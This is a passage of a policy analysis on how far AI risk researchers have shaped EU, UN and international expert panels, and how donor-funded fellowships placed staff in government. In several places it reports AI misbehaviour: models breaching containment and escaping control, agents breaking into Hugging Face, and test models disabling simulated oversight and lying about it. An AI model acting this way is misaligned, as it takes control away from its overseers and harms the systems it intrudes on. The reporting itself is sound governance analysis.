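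The Code's list of systemic risks is weaker evidence, although it looks more like the researchers' own agenda. Loss of control stayed on the main list from the first draft to the last, while large-scale discrimination moved to a secondary list in the third draft, despite protests from civil rights groups. But the Act's preamble had mentioned problems of control and models that copy themselves months before the chairs were appointed. The first draft of the Code treated the automation of AI research, another concern of AI risk researchers, as a separate systemic risk, but the final Code mentions it only among the capabilities that companies should consider.

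### The scientific panel

The AI Act requires the Commission to set up a scientific panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules. Members serve renewable two-year terms. They may not work for a company that provides AI systems or models, and they must publish their interests. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries.

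The Commission chose the members through an open call in the summer of 2025. In its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), it asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. Loss of control appears under two of these areas, one of which also lists misalignment, deceptive behaviour and recursive self-improvement. The call was bound to attract AI risk researchers, though a sceptic could also have applied as an expert on any of these topics.

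The Commission appointed all 60 members of the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts on 1 June 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The members nominated an AI risk researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh was the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

At least ten more members of the European Commission's list meet the definition:

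- Bengio and Anderljung, from the group that wrote the Code
- Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception
- Michael Chen and Hjalmar Wijk of METR
- Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center
- Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction
- Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI

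A broader count would add several specialists in biosecurity and AI safety. The rest of the panel includes lawyers, roboticists and experts on disinformation. Eleven members come from outside the countries that count towards the four-fifths quota, one short of the maximum. At least five of those eleven are AI risk researchers, so the Commission was evidently willing to give them nearly half of the limited foreign places it filled.

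The independence rule excludes people who work for AI companies but not people who work for organisations that evaluate AI models. A rule requiring outside evaluation creates work for such organisations, and the Commission already pays one of them. Members who advise the Office on testing may therefore be recommending more of the work their employers do, though the public declarations of interest help outsiders to judge such conflicts.

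### The power to issue an alert

The panel's strongest formal power is the qualified alert. The panel can send one to the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at European level, or that the model meets the legal conditions for the stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must give reasons and relevant facts. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or begin the process of taking measures against the provider. If it does none of these, it closes the alert. The two weeks begin only when the Office considers the alert complete, so a request for more evidence can delay the decision.

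An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members. The eleven members who are clearly AI risk researchers would have to persuade at least twenty others, many of whom have no professional stake in the idea of AI takeover. Only a member appointed to lead a particular task can ask the Commission to demand documents from a company, and even that request needs the support of a third of the panel. These thresholds make it hard for one school of thought to control the panel, and would give any alert it issued more authority.

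The pay rules also favour the Office's priorities. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but under the implementing regulation they earn a fee only for tasks the Office has requested. An expert with a full-time job would therefore have to work unpaid to investigate a danger that the Office did not want examined.

By late November 2026 the panel had not publicly issued an alert, although it had good reason for concern. On 9 October Virkkunen convened a special meeting on models that had escaped control, recursive self-improvement and whether people can still monitor what models do. The Office sent its first requests for information soon afterwards, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that the panel had advised it to do so. On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. Virkkunen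 said that the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

An alert would have added little at that point, because the Office can demand information without one and already wanted to. The panel's power to send alerts would matter more if officials were reluctant to act, perhaps because a company was European or an American president had threatened tariffs. The panel might have sent an alert confidentially, although nothing suggests that it did.

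The panel had some effect through ordinary advice. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, reports that members contributed questions to the requests. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the company had changed since. Although the account comes from the institution that made the decision, it doesn't show which questions the Office would have left out without the panel, and most competent investigators would have asked these three.

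It is also unclear what action can follow from the questions. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, and many of the incidents happened during testing. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Act would apply once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. A court may have to decide whether the official is right.

### A legal mandate and the officials who apply it

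A European appointee depends less on a patron than a British or American one does. Abolishing the panel would require a change to the Act, so no commissioner can do it alone. Members have fixed terms, and the Commission can dismiss them only on limited grounds, such as losing their independence or breaching confidentiality. The law also requires the Office to consider the panel's alerts, whereas a British minister can leave a letter unanswered.

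But the law does more to protect the panel's existence than its influence, and the AI Office could ignore the panel without breaking the rules. The Office and the Commission's research service provide the panel's secretariat, and the Commission chooses who works on each task and whether members keep their seats after two years. The adviser's post, which the Act does not protect, stayed vacant for about two years while officials carried on without a chief scientist.

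The officials also face pressures that the researchers don't. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reported that civil society groups had urged the Commission to use its powers early. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Donald Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A scientist can recommend action against an American model on the evidence alone, but the commissioners who approve it also have to think about trade. For now, officials who need the panel's knowledge have good reason to listen to it, though that need may shrink as the Office hires its own specialists.

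Few departures are known. The people who drafted the Code left when their work was done, and at least three of the nine who drafted its safety chapter, Bengio, Samwald and Anderljung, returned as panel members. Bertuzzi mentioned a departure from the Office's leadership in late 2025 but did not connect it with AI risk. The Commission's list of panel members still had 60 names in November 2026, including Abate, who may therefore sit on the panel while also advising the Office it serves.

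### The six tests

| Test | Mark | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formal powers | Partly met | The panel can issue alerts and publish opinions, but has no budget or staff of its own |
| Origin of the appointment | Partly met | The Commission sought expertise in loss of control, but selected for skill rather than opinions |
| Costly advice | Partly met | The Commission approved outside evaluation despite opposition from companies, in a narrower form |
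| Trace | Partly met | The Code's drafts lead to a rule that the Commission now applies, but others wanted it too |
| Survival | No evidence | Ursula von der Leyen has led the Commission throughout, and the panel's first term runs until 2028 |
| Successor | No evidence | The adviser, the head of safety and the panel members are the first to hold their posts |

The mark for costly advice is the first in any of the three jurisdictions to rise above "no evidence". It rests on the Code, whose drafters wrote the text themselves and publicly defended it against companies with much to lose. Supplying expertise is so far the better explanation of the panel's role, since the panel has mainly helped officials ask questions they were already inclined to ask. An alert from the panel that led the Commission to restrict a model against its own officials' wishes would be strong evidence of influence.

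## Do seats on international expert panels carry influence?

Unlike the EU's scientific panel, international panels on AI can't send alerts that officials have to answer. They publish reports, and their rules bar them from recommending policies. AI risk researchers have used these panels to present loss of control as a serious scientific question, in texts that experts from dozens of countries helped to write or review, but examples of governments acting differently as a result are much harder to find.

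### The International AI Safety Report

The 30 countries at the Bletchley summit backed the report that Britain commissioned from Yoshua Bengio, and the British AI Safety Institute hosted the report's secretariat, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

The rules set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gave its chair, Bengio, a good deal of power over the text. The chair decides the scope, the writers and the final wording. An advisory panel of government nominees comments on drafts. If its members cannot agree, the chair decides, and anyone who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or appendix. Governments have more control over the climate panel, the IPCC, whose summaries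 they approve line by line.

Many of the nominees are officials. In July 2025, the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* included a lawyer from the American Commerce Department and a deputy director at Kenya's communications ministry. Yi Zeng, a professor nominated by China, does count as an AI risk researcher. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction.

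The writers also hold a range of views. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research in the writing group, but also Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who has argued that AI is a normal technology and that talk of superintelligence misleads policymakers. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who warn that AI could cause human extinction, and Kapoor's co-author Arvind Narayanan.

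| | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 96 | More than 100 |
| Nominating bodies | 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD | 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD |
| Scope | Risks of general-purpose AI, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities |
| Summit | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |

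The figure of 96 comes from Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*, and the British government rounds it up to 100. The United States is the country missing from the second edition.

The change of scope may reflect Bengio's own priorities. With bias, privacy and copyright removed, the section on loss of control is the longest of the eight on particular risks, though only by about a page. A chair who cared more about discrimination would probably have cut something else. But the Bletchley Declaration had already listed control among the risks of frontier AI, and Bengio explained that the UN's new panel would cover broader concerns.

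### Three bodies at the United Nations

The UN has had three expert bodies that deal with AI, and AI risk researchers have been a small minority on the two larger ones.

| Body | Members | Who chose them | Term | Clear AI risk researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level Advisory Body on AI | 39 | The Secretary-General | 2023 to 2024 | Yi Zeng |
| Scientific Advisory Board | Seven outside scientists, plus senior UN scientists | The Secretary-General | Since 2023 | Bengio |
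| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | February 2026 to February 2029 | Bengio |

The High-level Advisory Body also included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk. Like Ian Hogarth in Britain, he is an investor, so a strict count of researchers excludes him. The Advisory Body was temporary and gave policy advice. The Scientific Advisory Board advises the Secretary-General and senior UN staff on all areas of science, so AI is only part of its work.

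The scientific panel is the most important of the three because it has a standing mandate to assess non-military AI every year. The General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres chose a list that balanced expertise, region and gender, with no more than two members of any nationality.

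The United States had come to oppose the panel by the time the General Assembly voted on the list of members on 12 February 2026. The vote was 117 in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel and the related Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to a Russian member whom it linked to a state-owned bank. Two Americans took seats despite their government's vote.

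Bengio is the only one of the UN panel's 40 members who clearly meets the definition of an AI risk researcher, compared with at least 11 of 60 on the EU's panel. The difference probably comes from how the two institutions recruited. The European Commission listed loss of control among the areas of expertise it needed, while the UN wanted a wide range of disciplines and regions. Even so, the UN panel's members elected Bengio co-chair in March, alongside Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. At least four other members had also worked on the Safety Report: Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as senior advisers, and Hoda Heidari as a writer of the first full edition.

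### The UN panel's first report

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared on 1 July, less than five months after the Assembly appointed the panel. Much of it deals with unequal access to computing power, neglected languages, jobs and children's rights. None of its eight main findings is chiefly about loss of control, although one covers AI agents and another covers models that deceive their testers.

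But the executive summary contains sentences that an AI risk researcher might have written. The panel warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also found a lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and growing evidence of agents violating their instructions.

The members declared a "broad consensus" but added that nobody had to endorse every point, so it is unclear whether the other 39 were persuaded or accepted a co-chair's paragraph without agreeing with it. Either way, specialists in farming, health and linguistics put their names to a document that treats catastrophe as a possibility.

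The UN panel probably took the phrase "evidence dilemma" from the Safety Report, which Bengio's other panel produced. The Safety Report uses the phrase to describe a problem for policymakers, who may choose the wrong measures if they act early and may act too late if they wait for proof. The UN panel used it for nearly the same problem. This is good evidence that the Safety Report influenced another panel, but not that either panel influenced a government.

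### How a seat differs from a post

Members of either panel have no staff or budget and cannot order anyone to test a model. The British institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, run the secretariat for the Safety Report, and the UN's technology office coordinates the other panel's. Both panels mainly summarise other people's research.

A researcher with a government post can produce new evidence. When Bengio and colleagues discuss whether models could copy themselves to other computers, they reproduce test results from the British institute. In this case, panel members passed on government researchers' findings to governments that have no testing institute.

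Relying on published work also makes the reports slow. In February 2026 the Safety Report judged that AI systems could not yet operate alone for long enough for a loss of control to occur. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack did not disprove that judgement, but it made the five-month-old report look dated. The Safety Report's team had already published two short updates in 2025 to keep up, and the UN panel can issue briefs between its annual reports.

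The two panels differ in how far they must satisfy governments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested letting an advisory council revise the wording by a two-thirds majority, to encourage political support. The UN decided against any such review of the findings. This protects the scientists, but governments can more easily ignore findings whose wording they never approved. The Safety Report takes a middle course, since government nominees comment on the draft but cannot block it.

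Counting seats also exaggerates how widely governments have turned to AI risk researchers, because one person can hold several. Bengio alone would count six times, having advised Britain's taskforce, joined the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, chaired the Safety Report, helped to write the EU's Code of Practice, and taken seats on the European and UN panels. He is also one of the most cited computer scientists and a winner of the Turing Award, his field's highest honour, so any government that wants its panel to look authoritative has reason to invite him, whatever it thinks of his warnings.

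### How the writers handle disagreement

Writing for experts who disagree can mean describing a dispute without settling it, as the 2026 edition does in its section on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts find human extinction plausible. Others think that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The section cites six works for the first view and four for the second, and does not estimate how many experts hold either.

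They then break the question into three conditions. An AI system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. Even readers who find extinction far-fetched can agree that these are sensible things to measure.

The evidence on models' abilities is mixed. In laboratory tests, when researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", the models switched off simulated oversight and made false statements about what they had done. But they usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and they could not reliably complete the steps needed to copy themselves. The writers conclude that loss of control is "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

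Both camps can accept that sentence, because it gives worried researchers official recognition that the danger could be extreme while letting sceptics say that nobody has shown it to be likely. A minister can quote it in support of almost any policy. The writers come closest to giving advice when they add that managing the risk could require substantial advance preparation. They call this a key challenge for policymakers but recommend no particular measures.

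### What the summits adopted

The summits the Safety Report was written for are an obvious place to look for its influence on governments. Bengio's team presented the first full edition at the Paris summit in February 2025. The summit's declaration called for AI that is inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe, according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*. Safety was one of five aims, and the declaration did not require developers to guard against loss of control.

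The United States would not sign even this declaration. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. Britain, which paid for much of the report, did not sign either, saying the text was too vague about global governance and national security. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*.

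The report's second edition came out shortly before the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, contributed a foreword that praised model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises specific safeguards if a model reaches a given capability. He had evidently absorbed some of the technical content, but he also connected safety in India and other developing countries with inclusion and fair access to computing power and data, which were not the report's main subject. The summit produced no binding rules for companies that train frontier models.

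The most concrete summit result was the set of commitments sixteen companies made in Seoul in May 2024. The report then existed only in an interim version, and negotiators were already working on the commitments before it appeared. Since then the report has become longer and better supported, while the summits have moved away from its subject. Their official names changed from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi.

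The summits are a harsh test, though, because the host country sets the agenda and one powerful government can weaken a joint text. A report without recommendations also gives negotiators nothing to copy into a declaration. The summits are therefore fairly good evidence that the report did not change what governments promised one another, but weaker evidence about what officials learned from it.

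### Who cites the panels, and who stays away

Official documents cite the Safety Report, including Peter Kyle's letter about the renamed British institute. But Kyle was defending a decision he had already made, so the report may have helped him justify it without influencing it.

In June 2025 an expert group that California's governor had convened cited the Safety Report in its advice on frontier AI. Two of the group's writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, also wrote for the report's 2026 edition. California passed a law on frontier AI that September. The report is only loosely connected to the law, because the group drew on many sources and the report had not proposed a law. Australia's government only summarises the second edition on its website and names the Australian who sat on the advisory panel (Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025)).

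The clearest case of an international panel's advice leading to a government decision is the creation of another panel. In 2024 the High-level Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and the General Assembly created both the following year. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel the direct product of that recommendation. But others had also been calling for an IPCC for AI, and most members of the advisory body were not AI risk researchers.

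American support for the Safety Report ended between its two editions. The Commerce Department still had a nominee in July 2025. According to Bengio, American officials commented on earlier drafts of the second edition but declined to back the final version. The government gave no public reason, so it is unclear whether officials disliked the findings or international cooperation in general. But the American companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all appear among the reviewers.

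Losing the United States matters more than losing one name in 30 usually would, because most frontier developers are American and no other government could impose rules on them so directly.

### The six tests

| Test | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Formal powers | Partly met: the chair controls the text but has no budget of his own | Partly met: members can publish without UN approval |
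| Origin of the appointment | Partly met: Britain chose a famous scientist whose warnings were public | Not met: the UN sought a balance of expertise and regions |
| Costly advice | No evidence: the rules forbid recommendations | No evidence: the rules forbid recommendations |
| Trace | Not met: the summits adopted nothing specific to it | No evidence: the panel has published only a preliminary report |
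| Survival | Met: it outlasted Sunak and the loss of American support | No evidence: the first term runs until 2029 |
| Successor | No evidence: Bengio has been the only chair | No evidence: these are the first members |

Someone who gave more weight to Kyle's letter and the Californian advice could raise the Safety Report's mark for trace from "not met" to "partly met". The lower mark seems fairer because governments commissioned the report to inform their decisions and then had two summits at which to use it.

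### Shared facts or a substitute for action?

People who value these panels expect results to take time. Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued, from experience with problems such as climate change, that a shared scientific understanding is an important first step towards collective action. On this view, the reports matter because they give officials from different countries agreed facts to rely on when they negotiate. Carol Weiss observed that officials use research to orient themselves, which supports this view because such an effect would leave few citations.

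The opposite view is that a panel lets governments look concerned while committing them to almost nothing. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* notes that at the early summits governments and companies broadly agreed to address AI risks but avoided binding rules. Governments can commission another report instead of making such rules. Nominating an expert shows that a government takes the matter seriously, and because the expert isn't allowed to make recommendations, the government never has to explain why it rejected one.

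The American vote against the UN panel is weak evidence against this cynical reading. A government has little reason to oppose a harmless gesture, and the American delegate did warn against attempts to "regulate or stifle" technology. But the United States opposes a good deal of UN business on principle. On the day the Assembly created the panel, the United States was the only country to vote against a routine text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

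Andy Burnham's warning in November 2026 is more informative. It concerned a danger that the Safety Report had covered in two full editions, and the institute that helps run the report's secretariat was advising him. Yet his office credited the institute's own work and the heads of AI companies. The panels may have made it easier for a prime minister to raise the subject without sounding eccentric, but he got his evidence from people who had tested or built the models.

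So far the cynical view fits what governments have done at summits, and the hopeful view fits what has happened among experts. Guterres tried to connect the two when he launched the UN report in July, saying "We can no longer say we did not know," according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. He also told governments not to wait. A few days later the Global Dialogue met in Geneva, with the panel's findings as its scientific starting point.

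The panel's next annual report will go to the Dialogue's second session in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page. By then the panel will have lost Guterres, the patron who picked its members, because his term ends in December 2026. The Dialogue cannot regulate anyone either, so any rules for AI companies would have to come from national governments or the EU.

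## Did a funded network place its people in government?

Donors linked to effective altruism paid for much of the research and training that later qualified people for government work on AI risk. Their money also paid the salaries of some staff in the US Congress and federal agencies. But no public evidence shows that a donor chose anyone for the British or American testing institutes, which had few places outside donor-funded research and training to find people who could test frontier models.

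### The claim at its strongest

The largest donor is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funded research on AI risk years before governments took an interest, and it also paid for think tanks and fellowships in Washington. The people it supported told governments that the danger was serious. Governments that believed them needed specialists and hired from the same circles. If this account is right, the donors helped create both the demand for AI risk researchers and the supply.

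A week after Paul Christiano's appointment, the conservative magazine The Federalist (2024) accused groups funded by Open Philanthropy of "creating a pipeline into the Biden administration for Effective Altruists such as Christiano".

The grants were large for such a small field.

| Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University | $55 million, then $42 million | Before its 2019 launch; 2021 |
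| Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs fellowships | About $3 million, then $11.8 million | 2022; 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 |
| RAND | $5.5 million for AI risk, $10 million for biosecurity, $10.5 million for several projects | April, May and October 2023 |

Most of these figures come from a Politico investigation of October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Horizon's second grant appears in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Good Ventures' grant record *RAND Corporation* lists the last gift to RAND, to be spent at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. He put part of it into a training programme in technology policy.

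### What reporters documented

Politico found that Open Philanthropy paid for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through Horizon. The three senators who worked most closely with Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to need a licence to develop advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

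These placements are well documented, many of them on Horizon's website. Fortune (2023), retelling the story, described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence", which is hard to reconcile with Horizon having published the fellows' biographies. The source of the money was less obvious. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, told Politico that the programme seemed designed to mask its ties to Open Philanthropy, and called for full disclosure.

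The evidence that the fellows changed any bills is less direct. Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help with "drafting legislation", so some of them probably did. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan, and Congress never passed the plan. Politico wrote that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. This was an exaggeration, since Ian Hogarth's advisory board included several security officials and Britain had no regulation of advanced AI.

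Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. These statements suggest that the programme preferred applicants who shared those interests but did not test their beliefs. A fellowship that recruits partly through effective altruist circles would attract many applicants worried about these risks even without screening.

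Even so, not every Horizon fellow is an AI risk researcher. Some have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI, according to the Washington Examiner, which counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Jim Banks, one of the Republicans with a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. The bill fits the movement's support for export controls, but his office did not say whether the fellow had contributed, and a senator worried about China could have proposed it without a fellow's suggestion.

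### RAND and Biden's executive order

The best evidence that the network affected policy involves people who were outside government at the time. Matheny had founded CSET and worked in the Biden White House before he took over RAND. According to the Washington Examiner, he told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a major executive action due the following week.

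That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the reporting requirements that Biden's AI order imposed on companies. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both accounts appear in a letter from Senator Ted Cruz to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Cruz also wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee weeks earlier.

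If Cruz's comparison is right, the evidence linking RAND to the order is nearly complete. But AI companies and other experts were also proposing tests and reports, so those provisions may not have come from RAND alone. An AI researcher quoted by Liberty Nation said that helping the administration draft its own priorities would have been technical assistance, but that being the first to recommend key provisions made RAND an "influence operation". Think tanks often do both, and it is unclear from the published accounts how much of the order the White House had already wanted.

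Cruz, a Republican who favours light regulation, also sought a federal investigation of part of the network. *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence*, from the Senate Commerce Committee, reports that in late 2024 he asked the Justice Department to examine whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Oxford research group, had lobbied without registering as a foreign agent. No case appears to have followed.

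### The Trump administration's version

In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) explains that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced the funding of hundreds of groups to a small circle of donors. Sacks noted that 83% of people surveyed in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States.

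We can learn little about the donors from that difference, since the two countries differ in far more than their AI philanthropy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than extinction. If so, the donors failed to persuade the public of their main message, or public distrust has other causes.

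The attacks grew harsher in September 2026, after leading AI executives called for a slower pace. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quoted a Department of War post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, who joined the Super Intelligence Force weeks later, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that allies of the president were targeting Dario Amodei. By November, a White House memo had accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (AFP, 2026).

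None of this added evidence about hiring. In 2023, reporters had named specific fellows in specific offices, which anyone could check. Officials were now blaming a movement for the public mood, a claim that is much harder to prove or disprove.

### Who else could have tested the models?

The main reply to the claim is that governments had little choice about whom to hire. To test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, an evaluator has to design realistic tasks, get the model to perform at its best, and work out whether a model that failed a task lacked the ability or just did not use it. In 2023 people mostly learned these skills at a few AI companies or in small research groups. Donors funded many of the groups because hardly anyone else would.

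The appointments fit this reply, since Geoffrey Irving, Jade Leung and Christiano had all worked at leading AI companies. If a government had rejected everyone with a donor-funded past, it would have relied even more on former employees of the companies whose models it was testing.

Pay narrowed the choice further. The British institute's job advertisements have offered technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, while leading AI companies have advertised research jobs at more than $300,000 before shares. The American government also pays less than these companies. In June 2026 effective altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a job at the White House budget office, leading a team on federal AI policy, with a salary of $169,279.

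A large pay cut tends to select people who have another reason to take the job. They may want to serve their country or gain experience, and fear of an AI catastrophe is another strong reason. Low pay could therefore raise the share of worried evaluators without any help from a donor.

The long vacancies at the EU AI Office and the American institute also point to a shortage. Federal agencies had hired only 150 people into AI roles by April 2024, although Biden's order required more than 100 actions, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. Cruz suspected that agencies had filled the gap with outsiders paid by others. He may well have been right, but agencies would have had less need to borrow staff if they could have hired enough of their own.

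The shortage remained in 2026. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

This reply is more convincing for evaluators than for fellows in Senate offices. A fellow has to explain AI to a senator, and many academics and engineers who have never tested a frontier model could do that. Other programmes, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science's fellowships, also supply technical staff. Still, both supporters and critics told Politico that the network had grown largely because Washington lacked people who understood technology.

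### Four ways into a government post

A funder's opportunity to affect who gets a job depends on how the government hires.

| Channel | How it works | Who pays | Where a funder could affect the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | The agency advertises a post, scores applications, interviews candidates and checks their interests and security clearance | The government | By training candidates beforehand |
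| Direct appointment | A minister picks someone, and officials check for conflicts | The government | By recommending a name in private |
| Secondment | An agency borrows someone who remains an employee of a university or non-profit | Either side, by agreement | By funding the employer or the salary |
| Fellowship | A non-profit selects and trains fellows, who then find a host office | Usually the non-profit | By shaping who enters the programme |

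Fellowships give a funder the most room to influence who works in government. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon trains its fellows and helps them secure placements of one or two years. Hosts make the final choice, and Horizon says it does not direct fellows to particular offices. But hosts choose from people Horizon has already selected, and an office with a tight budget is unlikely to turn down a trained specialist who costs it nothing.

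Placements can also last beyond the fellowship. Every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Founders Pledge advises donors and was arguing for more funding for Horizon, but the result is plausible for people who had chosen a public service fellowship. By the summer of 2025 the programme had at least 85 fellows and alumni, according to Horizon's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*.

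Secondments are harder to judge because agencies do not have to report them to the government's personnel office. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits, and Matheny used it to bring Ben Buchanan from CSET into the White House. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and that the government reimbursed it every month (Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026)). Taxpayers therefore covered his time in the White House, although Open Philanthropy had funded CSET. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

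Direct appointments leave the least evidence. Someone from the network may have suggested Hogarth to Rishi Sunak or Christiano to Gina Raimondo, but nobody has shown that a donor did.

Conflict-of-interest rules for people entering government mainly cover money. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models when he took the British post. In the United States, criminal law bars federal officials, including people on secondment, from taking part in particular matters that affect their own finances or their employer's. It does not cover the finances of the employer's donors. Buchanan would have had to stay out of matters affecting Georgetown's finances, but the law did not treat Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic as Buchanan's financial interest.

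Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests. This stricter rule would close a gap, but it could bar most fellows from the subjects they know best, because foundations usually fund expertise in areas they care about.

### Would the rules have helped the donors' companies?

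Some critics suspected a commercial motive behind the warnings. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers also said funded staff were skewing the debate, according to Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*.

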